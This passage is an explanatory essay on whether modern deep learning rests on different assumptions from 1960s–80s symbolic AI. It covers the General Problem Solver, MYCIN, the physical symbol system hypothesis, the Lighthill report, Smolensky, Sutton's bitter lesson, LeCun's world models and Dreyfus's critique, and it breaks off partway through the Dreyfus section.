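# Does today's AI rest on different assumptions from the AI of the 1960s to 1980s, and what would show it?

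## What early AI assumed and why it stalled

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence for, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illness or holding a conversation. The field got its name in 1955, and for about three decades most of its researchers worked on symbolic AI, also called classical AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"). They wrote programs that represented knowledge as explicit symbols and reasoned by applying stated rules to them. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Neural networks are as old as the field, but relatively few researchers worked on them for most of the early period.

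Symbolic AI fell far short of its founders' predictions. Many people now argue that the present wave will not stall in the same way because it rests on different foundational assumptions, meaning beliefs about what intelligence is or how to build it that researchers take for granted. This argument conflates whether the assumptions have changed with whether the present approach is closing in on general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. These questions need separate answers, because new assumptions could also fail and the old ones might have needed only faster machines. The comparison has to start with what the early researchers believed, and their programs are the best evidence of that.

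### Search: the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, described the Logic Theorist in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). The program proved theorems of formal logic using rules of thumb. Around 1957, they introduced the General Problem Solver, which they meant to be independent of any one subject. Its central method, means-ends analysis, was to compare the present situation with the goal, pick out a difference, and apply an operation that reduces it.

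Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, illustrated the method with school algebra. In the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, the marks "5", "x", "+" and "=" are symbols, and the equation is an expression built from them. The rules let a solver add or subtract the same quantity on both sides, or multiply or divide both sides by the same quantity, because these steps don't change the solution. The goal is an expression of the form "x = some number".

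A crude program could solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 by trying one number after another. A program using means-ends analysis compares the equation with the form of a solution, x = a number, and removes the differences. It solves this equation in three steps, with no wrong turns. It subtracts 2x from both sides to remove the 2x on the right, which gives 3x + 3 = 15. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the 3 on the left, which gives 3x = 12. Finally, it divides both sides by 3, which gives x = 4.

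Few problems are so tidy. In chess or theorem proving, many moves are legal at each point, and nothing in the position shows for certain which one leads to the goal. The possible moves form a tree that the program has to explore. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which branch to explore next and which to skip.

### Rules: MYCIN

By the 1970s researchers had shifted their effort from general methods of reasoning to knowledge of particular subjects. They built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built to advise physicians on blood infections, is among the best documented. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces its Rule 36: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. Certainties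 run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program retrieved all the rules with conclusions about identity, including Rule 36, which depended on the organism's stain, shape and oxygen requirement. If one of these was missing, finding it became a new goal, and the program retrieved the rules for determining it. If the rules could not supply the answer, the program prompted the physician for it.

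The arithmetic was simple. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* works through a similar rule, under which a gram-negative, rod-shaped, aerobic organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae* family with certainty 0.8. If the stain has certainty 1.0, the shape 0.8 and the oxygen requirement 0.6, the conditions together get the lowest of the three values, 0.6. Multiplying that by the rule's own certainty, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors* describes, gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

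Because each rule was a separate, readable statement of medical knowledge, MYCIN could explain why it asked a question. A physician who typed WHY saw the rule under consideration, and typing WHY again showed the goal behind it. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether anyone had added a certain enzyme to a blood culture. The answer helped determine whether the organism was a contaminant, which helped determine whether it was causing disease and, in turn, whether to treat it.

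A medical expert stated each piece of this knowledge in English, and a programmer coded it by hand in LISP, the main programming language of AI at the time. The collection grew from 200 rules in the original system to about 500 in 1978.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's lecture turned this practice into a general claim about minds. A physical symbol system, as they defined it, contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of symbols standing in some physical relation, such as one next to another. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further notions tie the structure to the world and to action:

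- An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it.
- The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

MYCIN has both designation and interpretation. Its label for an organism gives the program access to everything recorded about that organism, and each of its rules is data that the machine can also run. Newell and Simon added conditions of completeness, including that a symbol may designate any expression and that expressions persist until something changes them. As they intended, an ordinary general-purpose computer comes very close to meeting their definition of a physical symbol system.

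Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, not that every computer is already intelligent. "General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as a human's. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

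Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They called this an empirical hypothesis that "could indeed be false". They cited twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work and parsed sentences as evidence that such systems are sufficient. To argue that they are also necessary, they pointed to psychology, where symbolic models of human problem solving had done well. They also counted the absence of any specific competing hypothesis as evidence, which is the weakest part of their case because it holds only until someone proposes one.

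A second claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that such systems solve problems by searching. They represent solutions as symbol structures, which they generate and modify step by step until one passes the test for a solution. Search is unavoidable because computing resources are limited, but the amount of search does not measure intelligence. In the algebra example, the program knows enough to go straight to the answer, and Newell and Simon saw that directness as the intelligent part.

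### Six assumptions

Nobody in the early programme drew up a full list of its assumptions. This report groups them into six below so that later approaches can be compared with the early one point by point, though other groupings would be reasonable.

1. *Computation*: intelligence is a kind of computation.
2. *Explicit symbols*: the computation works on symbols that stand for things, in structures a person could read.
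3. *Stated knowledge*: people can state what an intelligent system needs to know and write it in.
4. *Guided search*: solving a problem is searching among possible solutions with the help of heuristics.
5. *Disembodied mind*: a mind needs no body and no social life.
6. *Small to large*: methods that succeed on small problems will extend to large ones.

Newell and Simon argued openly for the assumptions of computation, explicit symbols and guided search. The other three assumptions were closer to working habits. One was that researchers could study the mind without a body. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, recorded a growing view that research on robot reasoning did not need a physical machine with an eye and a hand. Programs could work from written statements about blocks on a table instead. The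 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already attacking the idea of a mind without a body.

Researchers built "microworlds", simulated settings simple enough for a program to handle completely, on the assumption that methods that worked there could be extended to larger settings. The most famous microworld program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. It held typed conversations about a table of coloured blocks, obeyed commands to move them and answered questions about what it had done. The world was so small that Winograd could write each verb as its own piece of program. Researchers hoped the techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general, but they did not. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's well-known dialogue and that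 it was never reliable, even when dealing only with blocks.

The six assumptions were not equally central, and there is some disagreement about which mattered most. Goel argues in *Looking back, looking ahead* that the symbolic school was committed to knowledge and its use in reasoning, and that the symbols often just stood for the knowledge. That fits MYCIN better than it fits the General Problem Solver. If Goel is right, the source of a system's knowledge matters at least as much as the form it takes inside the machine when we compare early systems with present ones.

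### Why progress stalled

The first obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for guided search to handle. If every situation offers *B* choices and a program looks *D* steps ahead, the search tree has *B*<sup>*D*</sup> end points. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so there are about 1.5 million positions four moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, and more than two trillion eight moves ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can search roughly two moves further in the same time.

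Heuristics reduced *B* to one in the algebra problem, but they seldom shrink it that far. Newell and Simon conceded that selective search usually postpones the explosion without preventing it. They also noted that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while programs searched as many as a million. Masters instead recognise familiar patterns, about 50,000 of them by the lecture's estimate. So one way around the explosion was to give the machine far more knowledge.

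The second obstacle was the labor of entering knowledge by hand. Someone had to interview an expert, write candidate rules, run them on test cases, trace the errors and go back to the expert. Even a system that paid for itself required this work. XCON, which turned customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into working configurations, started with 480 rules, and the company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. The far more ambitious Cyc project set out to write down everyday common sense, but never became able to learn the rest by reading.

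A program needs a great deal of unstated knowledge to interpret ordinary language, and someone had to enter it. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* gives a classroom example: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun phrase in the second, a program needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Nobody would think to write down such a fact until the program got a sentence wrong, and such facts are endless. Attempts to encode them systematically failed. By about 1992, statistical methods that learned from large collections of text had displaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research.

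Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they tended to fail abruptly when a problem differed slightly from those they were built for. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) lists this first among their weaknesses and describes their results as unreliable at best at or beyond the edge of their stored knowledge. A MYCIN rule, for example, applied whenever its conditions matched, and those conditions included no check for whether the patient's illness lay outside the system's subject. The system lacked the common sense a physician could fall back on. It also did not learn from its cases, so its rules went out of date unless somebody revised them.

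The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is the difficulty of representing in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot moves a red block from a table to a shelf, and a rule states that the block is now on the shelf. The program cannot conclude from that rule alone that the block is still red, that a blue block is still on the table, or that the door is still shut. A programmer could add a rule for every such case, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require up to 100,000 rules.

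Planning programs got around this by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. The assumption works when the designer can list every effect in advance, as in a world of blocks. Outside such worlds, effects depend on circumstances. For example, moving a tray also moves any cup standing on it. The program then has to work out which of its facts an action might change, and checking all of them after each step soon takes too much computation. Logicians later found good solutions to the narrow technical problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged, but the problem of picking out what is relevant, when anything might be, remained unsolved for symbolic systems.

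### The Lighthill report and the expert systems crash

Two setbacks made these difficulties public, the first of them in Britain. In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, spent two months surveying the field for the Science Research Council. He found respectable though disappointing progress in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was scathing about the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included the search for general-purpose problem solvers. He concluded that programs did well to the extent that their programmers had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. His model of success was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data. A general-purpose program seemed as remote as ever, and the main general cause he singled out was a failure to recognise the implications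 of the combinatorial explosion.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were by definition devices for reducing it. He also objected that Lighthill's categories had no room for AI's main scientific business, the study of information and problem solving in their own right. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made much the same objection in the volume that carried Lighthill's survey. The objection is a fair defence of the field's purpose but a much weaker answer to the charge that general programs had disappointed. McCarthy partly conceded that charge, naming the General Problem Solver among the general schemes whose backers had published predictions that failed.

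Because of the survey, British AI lost the confidence of the academic establishment and of its funders for almost a decade. Sources disagree about how far the damage spread beyond Britain. Senator describes a first "AI winter", a period of scarce money and low interest, from the mid-1970s to 1980. Communications of the ACM instead reports that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s, and places the only real winter at the end of the 1980s.

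Nobody disputes AI's second setback, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Expert systems had attracted roughly $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone, by Senator's estimate, and governments in the United States, Japan and Europe had started large programmes. But companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. Firms that sold rule engines without the knowledge to go in them found that customers wanted that knowledge, which was the expensive part. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the computers built specially to run LISP. At the end of 1987 the US military research agency DARPA abandoned its flagship attempt at a self-driving land vehicle. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

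Symbolic AI failed as a route to general intelligence and, for most companies, as a business, but its techniques did much better. LISP introduced ideas such as conditional expressions and functions that call themselves, which other programming languages adopted, and the first proposals for letting many users share one computer came out of AI. Database products absorbed rule engines, and in the 1990s companies went on automating decisions with encoded rules under the name "business logic". Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, are still in use, as are proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical argument against stated rules. The failures of particular systems do not refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, because it is a claim about what some large enough, suitably organised system could do. The record counts most directly against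 two other assumptions, stated knowledge and small to large.

### How a current system is made

The best-known AI systems today are large language models. These are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. They are built with deep learning, which means training networks with many layers. A model starts with random weights, and nobody writes facts or grammar rules into it.

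In the first stage, pretraining, engineers divide a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is larger when that probability is lower. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The training program repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Senator describes the result as another way of capturing knowledge, extensive and easy to access but uncurated, sometimes wrong, and spread over so many weights that people can hardly inspect it.

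The second stage starts from the pretrained model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers and then with rewards. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each gets a score. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation reaches the right number. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This kind of training has helped produce models that write out many steps of working before they answer.

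Finally, developers put the model inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. The model only produces tokens. When its output contains a request to search a file or run code, the harness checks that the model has permission, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

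## The case that deep learning rests on different assumptions

The pioneers of deep learning see training as part of a different approach to AI, not a quicker way to build what MYCIN's programmers built by hand. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton that followed their Turing Award, describes "two quite different paradigms". In the first, inspired by logic, the essence of intelligence is sequential reasoning, and researchers design both the expressions that hold the knowledge and the rules that operate on them. In the second, inspired by the brain, the essence is learning representations, the internal codes in which a system holds information. Researchers design the procedure that adjusts the connections, and the codes emerge from training on data.

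### One task done both ways

Suppose a program has to finish the sentence "Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, so Ann is Cal's ...". A symbolic programmer writes a rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program substitutes Ann, Bob and Cal for X, Y and Z and returns "grandparent". The rule works for any three names, and anyone can read and check it. But it doesn't apply to "Cal's mother's father" until somebody adds that mothers and fathers are parents.

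A neural network turns the words into lists of numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and ends with a score for each possible next word. Say only three words are in the running, and the scores are 2.0 for "parent", 1.0 for "grandparent" and 0.0 for "cousin". To get probabilities, the network raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by the total:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*s*<sub>3</sub></sup>)

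The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network prefers the wrong word.

The training text has "grandparent" at this point. The error, −log *p* for the right word, is 1.41. To reduce it, the training algorithm changes each score by the target minus the probability, where the target is 1 for the right word and 0 for the others. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the score for "parent" to 1.33, raises "grandparent" to 1.76 and lowers "cousin" to −0.09. The probabilities become about 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, so the right word is now the most probable, even though nobody wrote a rule about grandparents. The error falls to 0.60.

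Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, usually in much smaller steps, rather than adjusting the scores directly. The same weights also produce the scores for every other sentence, so one correction spreads to other cases. How far it spreads depends on how the network encodes words.

Bengio and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the second paradigm. A symbol in a logic program has no inner structure that matters, so a rule about TUESDAY has no bearing on THURSDAY unless another rule connects them. A network instead represents each concept as a pattern over many units, and each unit also helps represent other concepts. These patterns, called distributed representations, are vectors (lists of numbers), and similar concepts get similar vectors.

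A toy case with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let Tuesday be (1.0, 0.8), Thursday (0.9, 0.9) and banana (−0.8, 1.0), and let a word's score be its first number times one weight plus its second number times another. Correcting the network on a sentence about Tuesday adds a tenth of Tuesday's vector to the weights, which raises them by 0.10 and 0.08. Tuesday's score then goes up by 0.164 and Thursday's by 0.162, while banana's doesn't change. The network has learned almost as much about Thursday as about Tuesday, even though the sentence didn't contain the word "Thursday".

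### Smolensky's subsymbolic level

The argument that deep learning rests on a different theory of mind is much older than language models. Smolensky (1988) made it in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, when neural network research on the mind was called connectionism. The paper starts by contrasting a physics student who consciously applies a textbook rule with an expert who sees the answer at once. Symbolic researchers had assumed that the expert also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for roughly the concepts people use when they think aloud.

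Smolensky rejected that assumption and put three claims in its place. First, the state of a person's intuition at any moment is a vector of numbers. The vector changes according to an equation whose parameters, the connection strengths, are the person's knowledge. Second, a concept is a complex pattern over many units, none of which stands for the concept alone. Third, a complete and precise account of intuition is generally feasible only at the level of the units, so descriptions in terms of concepts and rules will leave something out or be only roughly true.

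One of Smolensky's examples was a network that turned English verbs into their past tense. It represented "go" as a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", rather than as a single unit.

Symbolic AI and connectionism differ in the level at which an exact account of thinking can be given, whatever machine does the work. Ordinary computers can simulate neural networks, and networks can carry out symbolic programs, but Smolensky argued that neither fact removes the difference. A network that merely runs a rulebook is still symbolic AI on unusual hardware, and he wrote that such an outcome would be a genuine defeat for connectionism. When an ordinary computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activity levels and connection strengths, and none of them means "go" or "grandparent".

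This is the clearest case of a changed assumption. It contradicts the old belief that intelligence works on readable structures, and it could turn out false. McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, took it seriously. In a draft reply, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he found the subsymbolic level "plausible enough to be worth exploring", and he thought this applied even more to the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient.

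Smolensky claimed less than later enthusiasts did. He accepted that conscious rule-following, science and law depend on explicit rules, because people need knowledge in a form that others can check. He also thought it "far from clear" that networks had the power for high-level tasks, and expected a proper test to be at least a decade away. Networks have since shown that power in areas including mathematics and programming. His claim about levels of description is harder to test, because a network can perform very well whether or not a tidy set of rules describes what it does.

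### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), draws the line in a different place. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that in seventy years of AI research general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. The essay rests on four cases:

- *Chess*: the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game.
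- *Go*: the same thing happened twenty years later, with the addition that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.
- *Speech recognition*: in a competition sponsored by DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
- *Vision*: researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solids. Networks that learn from images replaced all of that.

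Sutton argues that although the cost of computation falls exponentially, it looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the added knowledge has made the program too complicated to benefit from faster machines. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity, not what those methods would find.

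The chess case fits badly with a contrast between symbols and vectors, because Deep Blue, Kasparov's opponent, searched through explicit positions and hardly learned at all. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton recalled that researchers used to call general methods such as search and learning "weak", and methods that drew on human knowledge "strong". The weak methods, he said, have "just totally won". By this division, the General Problem Solver is closer to the winning methods than MYCIN is, although both are symbolic AI. The break Sutton describes is mainly about where knowledge comes from, and only secondarily about the form it takes inside the machine.

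Sutton's four cases don't establish a general law. He chose them to support his own argument, and each has a clear measure of success, which many human tasks lack. He told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one seventy-year period and need not hold for the next seventy.

### What changed and what stayed

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a 2022 essay in Noema magazine, Browning and LeCun reduce the dispute to whether people must build symbol manipulation into a machine or the machine can learn it. On the first view, which they associate with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the ability to handle symbols underlies much of common sense, and a system that lacks it at the start will never acquire it. On the second, which Browning and LeCun favour, people invented symbols to coordinate with one another, and both children and machines can pick up their use through general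 learning. A network then needs no internal symbols as long as it uses symbols correctly. Browning and LeCun also point to symbolic AI's trouble with vague concepts. Nobody can write a rule that covers every chair, but a network that has grouped many pictures of chairs can classify a new one by its similarity to them.

Set against the six early assumptions, the position comes out like this:

| Early assumption | Status | What deep learning's advocates believe |
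| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Kept | Intelligence is computation, on numbers instead of statements |
| Explicit symbols | Dropped | Concepts are patterns of activity that need not be readable |
| Stated knowledge | Dropped | People design the learning procedure, and training finds the knowledge |
| Guided search | Changed | Programs search at a much larger scale, with learned guidance |
| Disembodied mind | In dispute | Some think text is enough to learn from, others want video or action |
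| Small to large | Changed | One general method keeps improving with more data and computing power |

Deep learning changed search in two ways. Training a network is a search through possible settings of its weights, and it uses the slope of the error to choose the direction of each step, where early programs used rules of thumb. Programs such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player, still search through possible moves as the old chess programs did, but they use heuristics that a network has learned to identify promising positions.

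The belief that small successes extend to large ones survives in deep learning as a belief in scaling, and researchers in the field disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues expected more data and computation to improve existing systems a great deal, but they also wrote that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. They also kept the aims of symbolic AI. They wanted networks that compute with vectors and can still reason in deliberate steps, recombine pieces of knowledge and handle abstract variables.

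### Sutton's and LeCun's doubts about language models

Two of the people who did most to make this case doubt that large language models are the right form of learning. One of them, Sutton, told Patel that such a model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to predict what will happen. He argued that the model has no goal in the world, so in normal use it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and it does not change when something unexpected happens. He also applied the bitter lesson to these models. They depend on human knowledge in the form of internet text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

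About a week later, Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and learning from reward are not opposites, because predicting the next token is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. More importantly, developers have trained language models with rewards until they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such training could not have made progress from random weights. AlphaGo learned from human games first and still became superhuman, though its successor AlphaZero was better without them. Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, a finite resource that an economy may need on its way to something better.

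That is a good answer to the objection that language models have no contact with right and wrong answers. As Patel grants, it does not answer the other objection, that the models do not keep learning on the job. A harness can store notes and feed them back to the model, but the model's weights do not change.

Sutton has since narrowed his objection. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he holds that discovery takes variation, evaluation and the retention of what works, and that ordinary generative AI lacks evaluation. But he counts AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes checkable proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". This is a large concession, because Claude Code consists of a language model and the software that runs it. The dispute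 is no longer over whether language models can take part in discovery, but over how far they can do so beyond tasks with a clear test.

In August 2026, on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in an area where symbolic methods had held out. In his opinion, skilled use of language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He also criticised the industry's main answer to the shortage of human text, which is to train on synthetic data (examples generated by programs or other models), arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. Javed, his former student and co-founder, added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

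The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* reports mixed evidence on synthetic data. In a 2024 study, models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse. Other researchers found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when the two accumulate together. Sutton's objection is also weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. His alternative is unproven at scale. Each weight would learn how fast it should change, so that new learning does not erase old learning, and the network would keep adding units with random weights. He and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they hope to build this in the next couple of years.

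LeCun argues that language models lack grounding in the physical world. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code, but says this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". AMI is working on world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* says AMI's approach learns abstract representations from video and spatial data and leaves out details that a generative model would try to reproduce. That article describes world models as complementary to language models, a milder position than the "dead end" that Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, attributes to LeCun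 in July.

LeCun did not soften his view after Anthropic's Levent Alpoge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his post of 22 November, in which he wrote that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. One user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is fair, but 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep, so on LeCun's figures the car still needs thousands of times more experience. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's post is a reasonable complaint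 about how much data machines need and how uneven their abilities are, but it is weak evidence about how much further language models can go in the areas where they are strong.

Sutton and LeCun criticize language models, but neither wants to go back to hand-written rules. The systems they propose are networks that learn their own representations, so they do not bring back either of the two assumptions that deep learning dropped.

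### Whether the change matters

Adopting a new method does not always mean adopting a new assumption. Smolensky disagreed with Newell and Simon about what intelligence is, but a developer today may use the same algorithms simply because they work, with no opinion about whether thought consists of symbols. The assumption about explicit symbols has therefore changed for certain only among people who make a claim about it, and whether their claim is true depends on what researchers find inside trained networks.

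The change is clearer for the assumption that people must state a system's knowledge explicitly. On that assumption, a system should know no medicine unless someone has written it in, but language models know a great deal without this. People still supply knowledge, though no longer as rules. Goel points out that they put prior knowledge into a network when they design it. For example, engineers use what they know about pictures to build image networks that recognise an object wherever it appears. Sutton acknowledges this too when he says that modern vision systems build in only a few such notions. For language models, people also wrote the text and chose what to reward.

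Even a complete change of assumptions would not by itself make success more likely. If hand-entered knowledge held the expert systems back, a system that learns its knowledge avoids that problem but may run into another. Neural network researchers, for example, already held the beliefs that Smolensky set out in 1988. Their assumptions had not changed when, by Browning and LeCun's account, networks went mainstream only in 2012, as large sets of labelled images and fast graphics chips became available.

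Better evidence comes from checking which predicted limits have held. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues listed three weaknesses: networks needed far more examples than people do, they performed badly when conditions differed from those in training, and their use for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning was "still in its infancy". The recent proofs show that the third weakness has largely gone. It went after developers began rewarding models for correct reasoning as well as making them larger, which fits the warning that scale would not be enough. LeCun and Sutton still press versions of the other two criticisms. Browning and LeCun note that in every period since the 1960s critics have said neural networks had reached a limit they could not overcome, and each time the limit proved temporary. That record is a reason to doubt the next such claim, but someone who thought the assumptions had never changed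 could cite it too.

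## The case that both approaches share their deepest assumptions

Some critics accept that deep learning gave up readable symbols and hand-written rules, but think both approaches share a more important assumption, that computation can make a machine intelligent without it having a body, growing up or belonging to a society. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in 1964, made the most influential version of this case. He rejected another, much shorter argument that nothing has changed, which depends on the word "symbol".

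### The wide reading of "symbol"

A digital computer stores everything as strings of zeros and ones, and mathematicians who study computation call these digits symbols. In this broad sense, any program manipulates symbols by rule, so a language model is as much a symbolic system as MYCIN.

In a common 16-bit format, a computer stores a network weight of 0.5 as 0011100000000000. This string stands for a number, and the computer follows exact rules when it multiplies that number by another. But the string doesn't stand for an organism, a chess piece or a grandparent, and usually nobody can say what the weight contributes to the network's answer. In MYCIN, the label for a gram-negative stain stood for something in the patient's sample, and a physician could read the rules that used it.

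Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought this ambiguity had misled the field. Alan Turing had shown that a very simple machine working on marks can carry out any computation. The brothers wrote in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that many researchers took this as proof that logic could capture all intelligence. In their view, these researchers had confused Turing's zeros and ones, which have no meaning of their own, with the meaningful symbols of AI.

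The same issue came up in the 1990s, when some researchers argued that symbolic models could not explain how people act in everyday situations. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the symbolic account and extended it to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle using camera images. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, replied that Newell and Simon's hypothesis about what general intelligence requires breaks down when ALVINN is forced into this "already bulging symbolist tent". Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, agreed that "symbol" can usefully describe words, smoke signals and maps in the brain, but argued that a science of symbols has to distinguish between them.

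The critics have the stronger argument. Newell and Simon's definition lends itself to the wide reading, since an ordinary computer comes close to meeting it. But on that reading payroll programs and weather simulations are symbol systems too, so the label doesn't help predict which systems will be brittle or which methods will extend to harder problems. The claim that old and new AI both manipulate symbols is then true, but it means only that both are computation, which deep learning's advocates never denied. The claim would be informative on the narrow reading, where symbols stand for things in structures that a person could read, but engineers do not build language models that way.

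Dreyfus (1992) also stated, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that computers running simulated networks "do not count as physical symbol systems". He doubted networks for other reasons.

### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Dreyfus first set out his critique at book length in 1972, in *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that AI researchers stayed optimistic, despite poor results, because of four assumptions. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives a plain account of them:

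- *Biological*: the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- *Psychological*: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- *Epistemological*: people can express all knowledge in formal rules, and a computer can use those rules to reproduce intelligent behaviour.
- *Ontological*: everything in the world that matters to intelligence consists of separate facts, each independent of the others.

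A trained network does not need the biological assumption. Its inventors borrowed the idea of connected units from the brain, but whether the network works does not depend on how real neurons behave. Dreyfus noticed in 1972 that the assumption would not even have helped symbolic AI. If the brain turned out to be digital, it might still be a mass of randomly connected neurons, and a program simulating it would contain no heuristic rules. Networks do not need the psychological assumption either, because an engineer can train one without any theory of how people think.

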